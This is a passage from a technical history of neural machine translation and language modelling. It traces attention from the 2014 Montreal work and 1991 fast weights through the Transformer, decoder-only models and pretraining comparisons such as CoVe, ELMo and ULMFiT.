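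Vision researchers had earlier used the word "attention" for choosing which parts of an image to look at. In 2010 Hugo Larochelle and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to recognise images from a few glimpses, each sharp only near its centre, and to choose where to look next. In 2014 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind did much the same with a recurrent network, to avoid processing every pixel of a large image. Their network picked one place at a time, and since this choice is not differentiable, they trained it by trial and error with rewards for correct answers. Gundersen is right to include such work in the history of attention, but LLMs use the weighted average rather than glimpses.

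Two more rivals appeared in October 2014, a month after the Montreal paper. One, Memory Networks, by Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook, stored statements in a memory and answered questions about them. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) explains that the network retrieved the single highest-scoring statement, then scored the rest again to find a second one. The training data had to mark which statements supported each answer. The equivalent in translation would be marking the alignment of every training sentence by hand, which attention had made unnecessary.

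The other was *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), by Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind. It connects a network to an external memory, which the network reads through "attentional processes" that are differentiable end to end. One way of reading is to compare a vector from the network with every memory location, apply a softmax to the similarities and average the contents with the resulting weights, which is essentially the Montreal mechanism. The aim was for networks to learn simple algorithms, such as copying, sorting and recalling associated items. Bahdanau wrote in his email that the two groups had reached the same idea from completely different motivations, without knowing of each other's work.

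Together, these cases make it hard to claim that only translation could have led to attention. One came from work on handwriting a year earlier, and the other came within weeks from an attempt to build a trainable computer. Graves was involved in both, so they are less independent than they look, but he was not working on translation in either.

### Schmidhuber's claims for 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, traces the history much further back. Schmidhuber (2022) wrote *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* to debunk what he calls misleading histories of deep learning. In June 2026 he published an essay on a Munich group's work in 1991. In the preface, David Ha of Sakana AI writes that virtually every core building block of modern AI systems appeared within a few months of that year. For attention, the relevant work is a March 1991 technical report on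 "fast weights".

Most networks have parameters that stay fixed once training ends. In the 1991 design, a slow network learns to change the parameters of a second, fast network as the input comes in. At each step j it produces two vectors, which researchers today call a key k_j and a value v_j, and adds their outer product, a table of every entry of one times every entry of the other, to the fast network's table of weights W. Feeding a third vector q, the query, through W gives

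W q = (k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂ + … + (k_n · q) v_n

Retrieval from fast weights gives a sum of the stored values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) proves that this is formally equivalent to linearised self-attention, which is attention among the words of one text without the softmax. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, but anyone can check the algebra. Ba, Hinton and colleagues, who had no stake in the priority claim, had already seen the connection. Their 2016 paper, *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, proposed fast weights as a neurally plausible way to implement the attention used in sequence-to-sequence models.

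The difference the softmax makes is easy to see if each mechanism starts from the scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Mechanism | Weights on the three vectors |
|---|---|
| Attention with a softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Memory Networks, first retrieval | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fast weights of 1991 | 2, 1, 0 |

A difference that matters more for translation is that the fast network's table W stays the same size however many pairs the slow network adds to it, so the memories eventually interfere with one another. Schlag and colleagues themselves infer a limit on memory capacity for linearised attention. The Montreal design keeps a separate vector for every source word, so its memory grows with the sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues wanted to avoid a fixed-size memory, which the 1991 mechanism still has, though its table holds much more than a single vector.

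*Five Months in Munich*, akmaier's reply to the 2026 essay, accepts the mathematical ancestry and notes that Schmidhuber was already writing about learned "spotlights of attention" in 1993. The post, which akmaier wrote with AI help, objects that having an idea in a technical report is not the same as making it work at scale. It also adopts Schmidhuber's proposed rule that the inventor of a method gets credit for inventing it and the populariser only for popularising it.

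That rule settles who deserves which kind of credit, but a history of LLMs also has to trace which work influenced which. According to Bahdanau's email, the Montreal work did not draw on related papers from the 1990s, and nothing in the 2014 paper contradicts this. If so, the 1991 report shows that people could think of something like attention without working on translation, but it wasn't the source of the version that spread. Schmidhuber's group did directly influence neural translation through the LSTM, which came from work on learning from sequences in general. Sutskever and colleagues built their whole system from LSTMs, and Cho and colleagues modelled their gated unit on them.

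### What translation contributed

Sutskever and colleagues presented their method as domain-independent and named speech recognition and question answering as other problems of the same form. They chose English-to-French translation because the data, the test set and a baseline system's thousand candidate translations per sentence were publicly available. They used translation as a testing ground, as did the newcomers in Koehn's story. In *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, Neubig (2017) likewise teaches translation as representative of a much larger class of such problems, and notes that one could describe any computer program as mapping one sequence to another.

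Translation made the failure of a fixed vector easy for the Montreal group to see, because human translations contain sentences of every length and BLEU can be plotted against length. It also ruled out the easier solution that had worked for handwriting, which moved through the text in one direction only, because word order differs between languages. If the task had been to summarise a sentence's topic or sentiment, the vector would have had to hold much less information, and the network's designers might not have noticed the problem.

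BLEU scores made the improvement from attention hard to ignore. The Neural Turing Machine had a similar mechanism, but its inventors could show only what they called preliminary results on copying, sorting and recall, tasks with no established system to beat. Bahdanau and colleagues could report that attention added 7 to 9 BLEU points, and could compare their scores with that of Moses on a test already standard in the field. Two years later, in a paper on another subject, Ba and colleagues described attention as having "recently proved very helpful in sequence-to-sequence models".

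Translation research deserves much of the credit for the form of attention that spread, but less for the idea. If the Montreal group had worked on something else in 2014, the mechanism would probably still have spread through Graves's paper, though perhaps more slowly. Translation research deserves even less credit for the decoder. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom and the Google group both describe their decoders as recurrent language models conditioned on a source sentence, and the language model came from outside translation research.

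The Montreal researchers did not foresee how widely attention would be used. Their network computes a weight for every pair of source and target words, so translating a 30-word sentence into 30 words requires 900 weights. They thought this acceptable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but warned that it might limit the method's use on other tasks.

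## The Transformer: tested on translation, then reduced to its decoder

By 2017 attention was standard in neural translation, but most systems still used recurrent networks, which process words one at a time. This makes poor use of graphics processors, which get their speed from doing many calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network that kept attention and removed recurrence. It beat every earlier system on WMT's English-to-German test. Within a year, other researchers had dropped the half that reads the source sentence, and the remaining half, the decoder, became the usual network for LLMs.

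### Self-attention

In self-attention, each word draws on the words of its own text, whereas the decoder in the Montreal design of 2014 drew on the words of the source sentence. Vaswani and colleagues list earlier uses of self-attention in reading comprehension, summarisation, sentence vectors and textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata added self-attention to an LSTM for machine reading. In the same year Ankur Parikh, Jakob Uszkoreit of Google and two colleagues dropped recurrence and set a new record on entailment with about a tenth as many parameters as an LSTM. According to a footnote in the 2017 paper, Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea.

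Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, explains the advantage of self-attention with a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the" and ends in either "road" or "river". A recurrent network has to carry "bank" through every word in between to reach the one that determines its meaning, while self-attention compares the two words directly. Weaver had asked in 1949 which neighbouring words a machine should look at, and a model with self-attention learns this in training.

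The program multiplies each word's vector by three learned tables, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every word in the sentence. It divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, and turns the results into weights with a softmax. Then it averages the values using those weights. For all the words at once, the formula is

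Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V have one row per word, and QKᵀ is the table of dot products between every query and every key. Suppose keys have four entries, and the query for "bank" has a dot product of 2 with the key for "arrived", 2 with the key for "bank" itself and 4 with the key for "river". Dividing by √4 gives 1, 1 and 2, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58.

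Without the division, "river" would get 0.79. The effect is much greater with long keys. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d_k. The Transformer's keys had 64 entries, so a typical dot product would be about 8 in size, and the softmax would give a word that scored 8 e⁸ times the weight of a word that scored 0, or nearly 3,000 times. Almost all the weight would then go to one word, and a small change in the scores would barely change the weights. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done badly with long keys, since training depends on the effects of small changes.

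A single set of weights gives each word only one average, which blurs together information from different words. The Transformer therefore runs eight attention calculations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own learned tables. Each head produces 64 numbers per word, so the eight together produce 512, the size of a word's vector, and need about as much computation as one full-sized head. The heads learned different tasks. Two linked "its" to the noun it stood for, and many linked "making" to the distant words "more difficult".

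After attention, a small network processes each word's vector separately. The encoder and the decoder each have six such layers. Each decoder layer also has another attention step, whose queries come from the translation so far and whose keys and values come from the encoder. This step serves the same purpose as the Montreal mechanism.

### Word order, the mask and speed

Self-attention takes no account of word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give "dog" exactly the same vector. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position signal to each word's vector before the first layer. For the word at position pos, the entries numbered 2i and 2i + 1 are

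sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512)) and cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Some of these waves repeat about every six words, and others only after tens of thousands. Vaswani and colleagues chose them because they thought a network could easily learn to attend to words a fixed distance away, and perhaps handle texts longer than those in its training data.

The decoder also needs a mask. During training, the program feeds the whole correct translation into the decoder, so the network could look up the next word instead of predicting it. The mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later words to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e raised to minus infinity is 0, those words get no weight. The program also shifts the decoder's input by one place, so the prediction of word 5 can use words 1 to 4 of the translation but no later ones. It can then train on every prediction in the sentence at the same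 time. After training, the decoder must write one word at a time, because the later words don't exist yet.

For a text of n words and vectors of d entries, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations, and a recurrent layer n × d². With d at 512, self-attention needs roughly a seventeenth as many operations for a 30-word sentence but about eight times as many for a 4,000-word document. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that the sentences in translation are usually short enough for self-attention to need fewer operations. The Montreal group had worried about the same computational load in 2014. Even with long texts, a processor can do the operations of self-attention in parallel, whereas a recurrent layer needs n steps in sequence.

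### The scores

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on WMT's 2014 data, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. Training on one machine with eight graphics processors took 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for a larger one. They estimated the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each system, given here in billions of billions.

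| System | BLEU, German | Cost, German | BLEU, French | Cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system of 2016 | 24.6 | 23 | 39.9 | 140 |
| Convolutional network, which merges neighbouring words | 25.2 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 150 |
| Ensemble of convolutional networks | 26.4 | 77 | 41.3 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

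On the same French test three years earlier, Moses had scored 33.30 and the best attention network 28.45. The Transformer had a large lead in German, but in French it beat the best ensemble by only half a point. In French, the large model used about a sixth as much training computation as its single-model rivals, but in German it used as much as Google's recurrent system and more than twice as much as the convolutional one. The base model is better evidence of efficiency. In German it beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the convolutional network's training computation, though in French it trailed them all.

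These scores are from the final version of the paper. The abstract in the conference's online listing gives 27.5 and 41.1, while the conference paper itself gives 28.4 and 41.0. One sentence in the final version still has the older French score of 41.0.

Unlike the conference version, the final version also includes a test on English parsing, a task researchers had worked on for decades. The network read a sentence and wrote out its grammatical structure as a much longer sequence of symbols. Vaswani and colleagues kept nearly all the settings from German translation and trained a four-layer model on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. The score, F1, combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases the system finds. The Transformer got 91.3, against 88.3 for a recurrent encoder-decoder and 91.7 for the best specialised parser trained on the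 same data. With about 17 million more sentences it reached 92.7, and only two earlier systems had done better.

### What the inventors wanted

The inventors' accounts mostly describe translation as a test. Uszkoreit, who worked on natural language understanding at Google, presented the Transformer in an August 2017 blog post as a design "for Language Understanding" and treated language modelling, translation and question answering as the same kind of task. "Attention Is All You Need" ends with plans to apply the design to images, audio and video. An early design document was titled "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various ...". These documents are the most useful evidence because they date from 2017 or earlier, when nobody knew what the design would lead to.

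Illia Polosukhin, another of the eight inventors, connects the idea to question answering. According to Recall's *Illia Polosukhin On Inventing The Tech Behind Generative AI At Google* (2024), a summary of an interview, Uszkoreit proposed attention as a way to answer questions by reading a whole document in parallel. The account is second-hand, but it fits Uszkoreit's earlier work on entailment.

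Noam Shazeer, who proposed the scaled dot product and the multiple heads, had been working with LSTMs and co-wrote a 2016 study of how far recurrent language models could go. In *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch, he calls language modelling "the perfect research problem" because it is simple to define and has a huge amount of training data. He objected to LSTMs because modern hardware does arithmetic quickly but moves data slowly, so a program has to process many examples together to make loading the network's weights worthwhile. Doing so fills the memory and limits the size of the model and the length of the text. Shazeer joined the project after hearing colleagues in a hallway propose replacing LSTMs with attention. Translation and search come up in the interview as products that would benefit.

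Seven of the Transformer's eight inventors appeared together at a conference in 2024. NVIDIA, which hosted them and sells the processors that Transformers run on, reports that the team had set out to overcome the limits of recurrent networks. Aidan Gomez said the ambition to handle every type of data "was there on day zero". By then most of the inventors were running AI companies, and a general-purpose origin suits them better than a translation project does. Llion Jones's memory seems less likely to be biased in this way. He recalled that the team had been removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and was surprised when it got better. Such an experiment needs a score, and in the published comparisons the score came from translation.

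Translation was therefore more a test of the Transformer than its purpose, at least for Uszkoreit and Shazeer. The scores did not convince the paper's first readers that the Transformer was a general method. Christopher Potts of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that the paper was very understated and passed him by. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers his research team dismissing the Transformer that summer as "a flash in the pan".

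### Dropping the encoder

Seven months after the first version of the Transformer paper, a Google team that included two of the design's inventors, Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, applied it to longer texts. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) trained networks to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its title, the web pages it cited and the top Google search results for its headings. Their collection had about 2.3 million articles. The sources were often far too long for a network to process, so a program ranked their paragraphs by how well they matched the title and gave the network only the top of the list.

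The encoder-decoder Transformer did best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of source text and failed to learn with 2,000. Liu and colleagues removed the encoder, joined the source, a separator and the article into one sequence, and trained the decoder on it as an ordinary language model. Translation can take the same form, as the table shows with a sentence pair written as one text and separated by a slash.

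| Text so far | Token to predict |
|---|---|
| the | blue |
| the blue | house |
| the blue house | / |
| the blue house / | la |
| the blue house / la | maison |
| the blue house / la maison | bleue |

The model learns to predict English in the first three rows and to translate it in the last three. The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the English times the probability of the translation given the English.

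P(the blue house / la maison bleue) = P(the blue house /) × P(la maison bleue | the blue house /)

An encoder-decoder is trained only to predict the French given the English, while the decoder-only model is also trained to predict the English. IBM's translation system had multiplied the same two probabilities, but it took them from separate models.

Liu and colleagues made the change because it removed almost half of the parameters and let the network learn from its mistakes on the source text as well as on the article. They also suspected that when input and output are in the same language, an encoder and a decoder have to learn that language separately. That argument is much weaker for translation, where the encoder reads one language and the decoder writes another. The decoder-only Transformer was developed for a task in which the texts were long and all in English.

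The table gives the results for five networks. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. ROUGE-L measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much of the real article's wording appears in the output in the same order.

| Network | Source tokens | Log-perplexity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder with attention | 500 | 5.05 | 12.7 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 500 | 2.47 | 34.2 |
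| Transformer decoder only | 4,000 | 2.22 | 33.6 |
| Decoder only, cheaper attention | 11,000 | 2.05 | 36.2 |
| Decoder only, cheaper attention, more parameters | 7,500 | 1.90 | 38.8 |

The plain decoder-only model predicted the articles better than the encoder-decoder, but it had eight times as much source text to work from, and its ROUGE-L was slightly lower. When both were given 500 tokens, the encoder-decoder predicted better, scoring 2.47 against 2.60 (lower is better). Dropping the encoder helped because the network could learn from longer inputs. Only processor memory limited the plain decoder to 4,000 tokens. To go further, Liu and colleagues had some layers attend only within blocks of 256 tokens, while others merged neighbouring keys and values, cutting their number to a third.

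Two side results resemble the behavior of later LLMs. Liu and colleagues noticed in the outputs that their models had started translating people's names, such as writing an Indian politician's name in Hindi script. These translations were often correct and often absent from the real article, though some were in the wrong language and the team did not check them systematically. Liu and colleagues also trained a decoder to write a whole article from its title alone. Given "Wings Over Kansas", the name of an aviation website, it wrote a fluent article describing it as an album that entered the American charts at number one.

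Radford and colleagues adopted the decoder-only form for the first GPT, released in June 2018, and cited Liu and colleagues' result on document generation in favour of the Transformer. For tasks with two pieces of text, such as a premise and a conclusion, they joined the pieces with a separator, as Liu and colleagues had done. An encoder-decoder needs its training text divided into inputs and outputs, but a decoder can train on any text from beginning to end, so GPT could learn from books. In 2019 *Repurposing Decoder-Transformer Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* used the same form for a model that learned language modelling and summarisation together.

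### How much of the design depended on translation

Vaswani and colleagues compared variants of the Transformer on English-to-German sentences separate from the final test, reporting each variant's BLEU score and its perplexity on the human translations.

| Variant | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: 8 heads, 6 layers | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 5.01 | 25.4 |
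| 2 layers | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| 8 layers | 4.88 | 25.5 |
| Learned position signals | 4.92 | 25.7 |
| No label smoothing | 4.67 | 25.3 |

These comparisons are good evidence for the translation account, since the number of heads and layers in the 2017 model fits the translation scores. Researchers continued to test changes to the model on translation. In *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018) replaced the position signals with information about the distance between words, and supported the change with gains of 1.3 BLEU points in German and 0.3 in French.

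However, the two columns mostly agree. Next-word prediction alone would also have favoured several heads over one and six layers over two. The clearest exception is label smoothing, a training method that keeps the network from becoming too sure of the correct word. It made next-word prediction worse but raised BLEU by half a point, and Vaswani and colleagues kept it. The perplexities come from a translation task, so they can't show how the variants would have ranked on ordinary text, but they suggest that researchers working on language modelling could have arrived at a similar design. Shazeer was already interested in that problem.

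GPT left out the parts of the Transformer most closely tied to translation. It kept self-attention, the multiple heads, the mask and a signal for position. It dropped the encoder and, with it, the attention step that lets the decoder use the source text, which was the direct successor of the Montreal mechanism. GPT still used the softmax and weighted average from that 2014 mechanism, but the practice of applying them within a single text came from work on reading and entailment.

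Uszkoreit's example shows what a model loses without an encoder. An encoder has no mask, so its vector for "bank" can draw on "river" later in the sentence. In a decoder-only model, the mask prevents this, and the model can combine the two words only from "river" onward. This matters less when the model continues a text, since everything it writes comes after both words. In translation, the whole sentence is available from the start, so the restriction is unnecessary.

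In a 2024 CNBC story, Polosukhin said that Google began using Transformers in Google Translate in 2018 and that they brought a "massive improvement". By 2020 the service combined a Transformer encoder, the half of the design that GPT had dropped, with a recurrent decoder.

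## Pretraining: what models learn from translating and from predicting text

A decoder-only Transformer can train on any running text, but this does not show whether next-word prediction teaches a network more than translation does. In 2017 and 2018, researchers pretrained similar networks on each task and tested what they had learned. These experiments are the most direct evidence in the dispute between the translation and pretraining accounts.

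### Why a word needs more than one vector

Most neural language systems of the mid-2010s began by looking up a fixed vector for each word in a ready-made list, such as word2vec or GloVe, learned from large amounts of unlabelled text. A fixed vector cannot separate the meanings of an ambiguous word. "Bank" gets the same vector in "she opened an account at the bank" and "she fished from the bank", so that vector has to be a compromise between the two meanings. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also uses "bank" to introduce the alternative, in which a network computes a new vector for each word from the sentence around it.

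*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared GloVe and contextual vectors for the word "play". Its nearest neighbours in GloVe include "playing", "games", "players" and "football", which are nouns and verbs mostly about sport. The contextual neighbours depended on the sentence. When "play" referred to a baseball fielder's "spectacular play", the nearest match was a sentence praising another player's skill. When it referred to a Broadway play that an actress had signed up for, the nearest match was a sentence about actors with good roles on stage.

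Any network that reads a sentence produces vectors like these as a by-product. The encoder in the Montreal translation system, for example, had a state for each source word that depended on the whole sentence. After training such a network on a task with plentiful data, a researcher can discard its output layer and reuse the rest for a task with little data. The researcher can freeze the network, run each new sentence through it, and give its inner states to a second network as extra input. Alternatively, the researcher can fine-tune the original network by adding a new output layer and continuing to train it on the new task.

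### CoVe: vectors from a translation network

In *Learned in Translation* (2017), McCann, Bradbury and colleagues at the software company Salesforce took the idea from computer vision, where researchers routinely reused networks trained to classify photographs in the ImageNet collection. They thought translation could play the same role for language, because a translation system has to carry the whole content of a sentence into the other language, and because there was more data for translation than for most other tasks with labelled examples.

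"Learned in Translation" (McCann et al., 2017) trained a two-layer LSTM encoder, with attention in the decoder, to translate English into German. The paper then froze the encoder and concatenated its state for each word, called a context vector or CoVe, with that word's GloVe vector.

input(w) = [GloVe(w); CoVe(w)]

The semicolon means the two lists of numbers are joined end to end, 300 from GloVe and 600 from the encoder. The encoder took GloVe vectors as input, so even this method drew on monolingual text.

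McCann and colleagues trained three encoders on different amounts of parallel text. The smallest set had 30,000 image captions, the next about 210,000 sentences from TED talks, and the largest about 7 million sentences from the web, news, the European Parliament and EU press releases. The table gives validation scores for five of the seven datasets, using F1 for question answering and accuracy for the others.

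| Task | GloVe alone | With 30,000 pairs | With 210,000 pairs | With 7 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, single sentences | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| Sentiment, IMDb film reviews | 91.1 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Type of question, 50 classes | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Entailment | 87.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Question answering | 76.0 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.5 |

The largest encoder improved results on all seven datasets by 0.2 to 3.5 points, but the smallest made results slightly worse on three of them. More translation data generally gave better vectors, so a shortage of parallel text would limit the method.

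McCann and colleagues did not test a language model in place of the translation system, but they compared CoVe with skip-thought vectors, which come from a network trained on monolingual text to predict the sentences before and after a given one. CoVe scored higher on all five datasets, with 88.1 against 86.0 on entailment, for example. However, skip-thought represents a whole sentence as a single vector of 4,800 numbers, while CoVe gives one vector for each word, so the result may reflect the form of the vectors as much as the training task.

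### Pretraining on ordinary text

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained LSTMs on unlabelled text two years before CoVe. They tried next-word prediction and a "sequence autoencoder", which reads a document into a single vector and then reproduces the document from it. They adapted the autoencoder directly from the translation network that Le had built with Sutskever and Vinyals, training it to output the input text instead of a translation. Dai and Le noted that removing the autoencoder's encoder leaves an ordinary recurrent language model. Just over two years later, Liu and colleagues also removed the encoder from the Transformer.

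Dai and Le fine-tuned each pretrained network to classify film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. An LSTM without pretraining got 13.5 percent of the reviews wrong, and one that began with word2vec vectors got 10.0 percent wrong. The autoencoder lowered the error to 7.24 percent, slightly better than the best earlier result of 7.42 percent. The error for next-word prediction is 7.64 percent in their table but 8.98 percent in a sentence of the text. They guessed that next-word prediction did worse because it only teaches a network to look a few words ahead. On a collection of newsgroup messages, however, it did slightly better than the autoencoder, with an error of 15.3 percent against 15.6 percent.

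In 2015, the autoencoder, which owed more to translation, generally did better, but neither method needed parallel text. Dai and Le pretrained mostly on text from the same source as the test data, or from a similar one. For short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, adding 7.9 million Amazon film reviews to the autoencoder's training reduced the error from 20.3 to 16.7 percent.

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pretrained on general text instead. Their method, ULMFiT, first trains an LSTM to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia, then continues that training on text from the target task, such as film reviews, and finally trains the network to classify. Howard and Ruder thought earlier attempts had failed because fine-tuning destroyed what the network had learned in pretraining, so they gave the lower layers smaller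 updates than the upper ones. In the last stage, they began by training only the top layer and added one more layer after each pass through the data.

ULMFiT misclassified 4.6 percent of the IMDb reviews, against 8.2 percent for CoVe. When sorting questions into six types, ULMFiT misclassified 3.6 percent and CoVe 4.2 percent. With 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When ULMFiT could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many.

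Howard and Ruder correctly argued that next-word prediction has almost unlimited data in most languages and subjects, while translation does not, but this does not explain their result. At a rough guess of 20 words per sentence, the English half of CoVe's 7 million pairs would contain 140 million words, more than they used from Wikipedia. The difference in results probably came from fine-tuning the whole network, whereas CoVe kept its pretrained network frozen, and from the extra training on text similar to the test data.

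### ELMo

Contextual vectors from language models also appeared before CoVe. In May 2017, three months earlier, Matthew Peters and three colleagues published *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models*, in which they fed a language model's internal states into a system that labels words. Peters then led the work on ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), which appeared in February 2018.

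ELMo uses two language models, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one that predicts each word from the words after it. Training maximises the sum of the log-probabilities that both models assign to all the words of a text.

Σ [log P(w_k | w₁, …, w_{k−1}) + log P(w_k | w_{k+1}, …, w_N)]

For each word, the program joins the forward and backward states at each layer. This gives three vectors: h₀ for the word without context, and h₁ and h₂ for the two LSTM layers. The model for the new task learns how to mix them.

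ELMo = γ × (s₀ h₀ + s₁ h₁ + s₂ h₂)

The weights s come from a softmax, and γ scales the result. CoVe had used only the top layer. Mixing the layers matters because they hold different information. Peters and colleagues found that the first LSTM layer was better for identifying parts of speech and the second for identifying word meanings.

Peters and colleagues trained ELMo on about 30 million English sentences and added it to existing systems for six tasks, improving on the best earlier result in all six. On question answering, ELMo raised F1 from 81.1 to 85.8, a gain of 4.7 points. CoVe had gained 1.8 points when added to a different system. They also replaced CoVe with ELMo in McCann's classifier and tested it on sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Accuracy rose from 53.7 to 54.7 percent.

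Peters and colleagues also tested the two sets of vectors directly on word meanings. They ran a collection of text labelled with word senses through each network and averaged the vectors for each sense. They then assigned each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average. For example, if the average for "bank" were (0.1, 0.8) in the river sense and (0.9, 0.2) in the money sense, they would label a new "bank" with the vector (0.3, 0.7) as a riverbank. To test the vectors on parts of speech, they trained a simple classifier on them.

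| Vectors | Word senses, F1 | Parts of speech, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe, first layer | 59.4 | 93.3 |
| CoVe, second layer | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| ELMo's language model, first layer | 67.4 | 97.3 |
| ELMo's language model, second layer | 69.0 | 96.8 |

Always choosing the first sense in the dictionary scores 65.9, so CoVe's vectors did worse than a method that ignores context. ELMo clearly beat CoVe on both tests, but the two models differed in more than their training task. ELMo's LSTM layers had 4,096 units, against 300 in each direction for CoVe, and it had trained on over four times as many sentences. It also built its word vectors from characters. The tests therefore left open how well a larger translation network with more data would have done.

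### Equal data and equal networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, removed most of these differences. They trained a translation system on the 5 million English-German sentence pairs of WMT's 2016 news task, and trained language models on the English half, using LSTMs of similar size. For comparison, they also trained an autoencoder to copy each English sentence and left one network untrained.

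In their grammar tests, a classifier predicted a word's part of speech or supertag from the network's frozen state for that word. It chose among 45 parts of speech or 1,327 supertags, which record how a word combines with its neighbours. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" shows that it takes an object. The table gives the result for the best layer of each network. The last column shows results for a classifier trained on only 1 percent of the labelled sentences.

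| Training on 5 million sentences | Parts of speech | Supertags | Supertags, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in both directions | 96.6 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Language model, forwards only | 94.7 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| Copying the sentence | 92.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| No training | 93.8 | 85.4 | 62.0 |

The two-way language models beat the translation models, but by about half a point when the classifier had all the labels. They still won when trained on only 1 million sentences, scoring 96.4 for parts of speech and 92.5 for supertags, even though the translation models had trained on five times as much data. A lack of parallel text therefore does not explain why translation lost on these tests. Zhang and Bowman suggested that the tests might favour language models, because a language model has to make a prediction at every word, as does a system that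 labels words.

The forward-only language model, which resembles GPT, did much worse, trailing translation by eight points on supertags. Much of this gap comes from reading direction. The translation encoder reads the sentence both ways, while a forward model computes its state for "running" before it has read "the office". Even the untrained network, which also reads both ways, beat the forward model on supertags when labels were plentiful. The test therefore understates what a forward model can use when it answers a question after reading a whole text. Still, the paper's title is true of two-way language models but not of the forward-only objective that developers use for LLMs.

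Translation may teach less grammar because the decoder can use the source sentence, but this explanation fits copying much better than translation. The more the input reveals about the output, the less a network needs to learn about which words usually follow others. The perplexities are consistent with this. The copying network reached 1.0, meaning it assigned near-total probability to every correct word, while the translation system reached about 9 and the forward language model about 81. Training on copying also worked poorly, and on parts of speech it left the network worse than no training at all. But translation scored close to the two-way language models, probably because German word order and agreement force an encoder to keep track of English grammar.

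Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, compared 19 pretraining tasks and combinations of tasks. They pretrained a two-layer LSTM on each, froze it, and tested it on GLUE, nine English tasks that include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and detecting paraphrases and entailment. The table gives the average score and two of the nine task scores.

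| Pretraining | Sentences | GLUE average | Grammatical or not | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.2 | 16.9 | 81.7 |
| Language models, news | 30 million | 70.4 | 30.7 | 80.7 |
| Language models, Wikipedia | 4 million | 70.1 | 30.8 | 79.2 |
| English to German | 3.4 million | 68.1 | 16.7 | 82.4 |
| English to Russian | 3.2 million | 68.4 | 16.8 | 82.7 |

Pretraining on translation was no better on average than no pretraining. Scores for the untrained network had a standard deviation of 0.4 across repeated runs, so next-word prediction's lead of about 2 points is real but small. Most of that lead came from the grammar task. The Wikipedia models were trained on only slightly more sentences than the translation systems, so the amount of data again cannot explain much of the difference.

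Pretraining on translation did better than pretraining on next-word prediction on tests of similarity of meaning. McCann and colleagues had cited a similar earlier finding by Felix Hill, Cho and others, who compared single vectors for whole sentences. The result makes sense because translating a sentence requires preserving its meaning, while predicting the next word does not. A benchmark with more tests of meaning and fewer of grammar could have favoured translation.

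Wang and colleagues also tried translation as a second stage, after word prediction. An LSTM on top of ELMo scored 70.5 untrained, 72.1 after learning to translate into German, and 70.4 after Russian. BERT, a Transformer pretrained on ordinary text, fell from 78.8 to about 74 after either language, which the team attributed to the network forgetting what it had learned. Bowman worked on both this study and Zhang's, so they are not independent, but they used different tests, and neither found translation better than predicting text for learning English grammar.

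### From GPT to GPT-3

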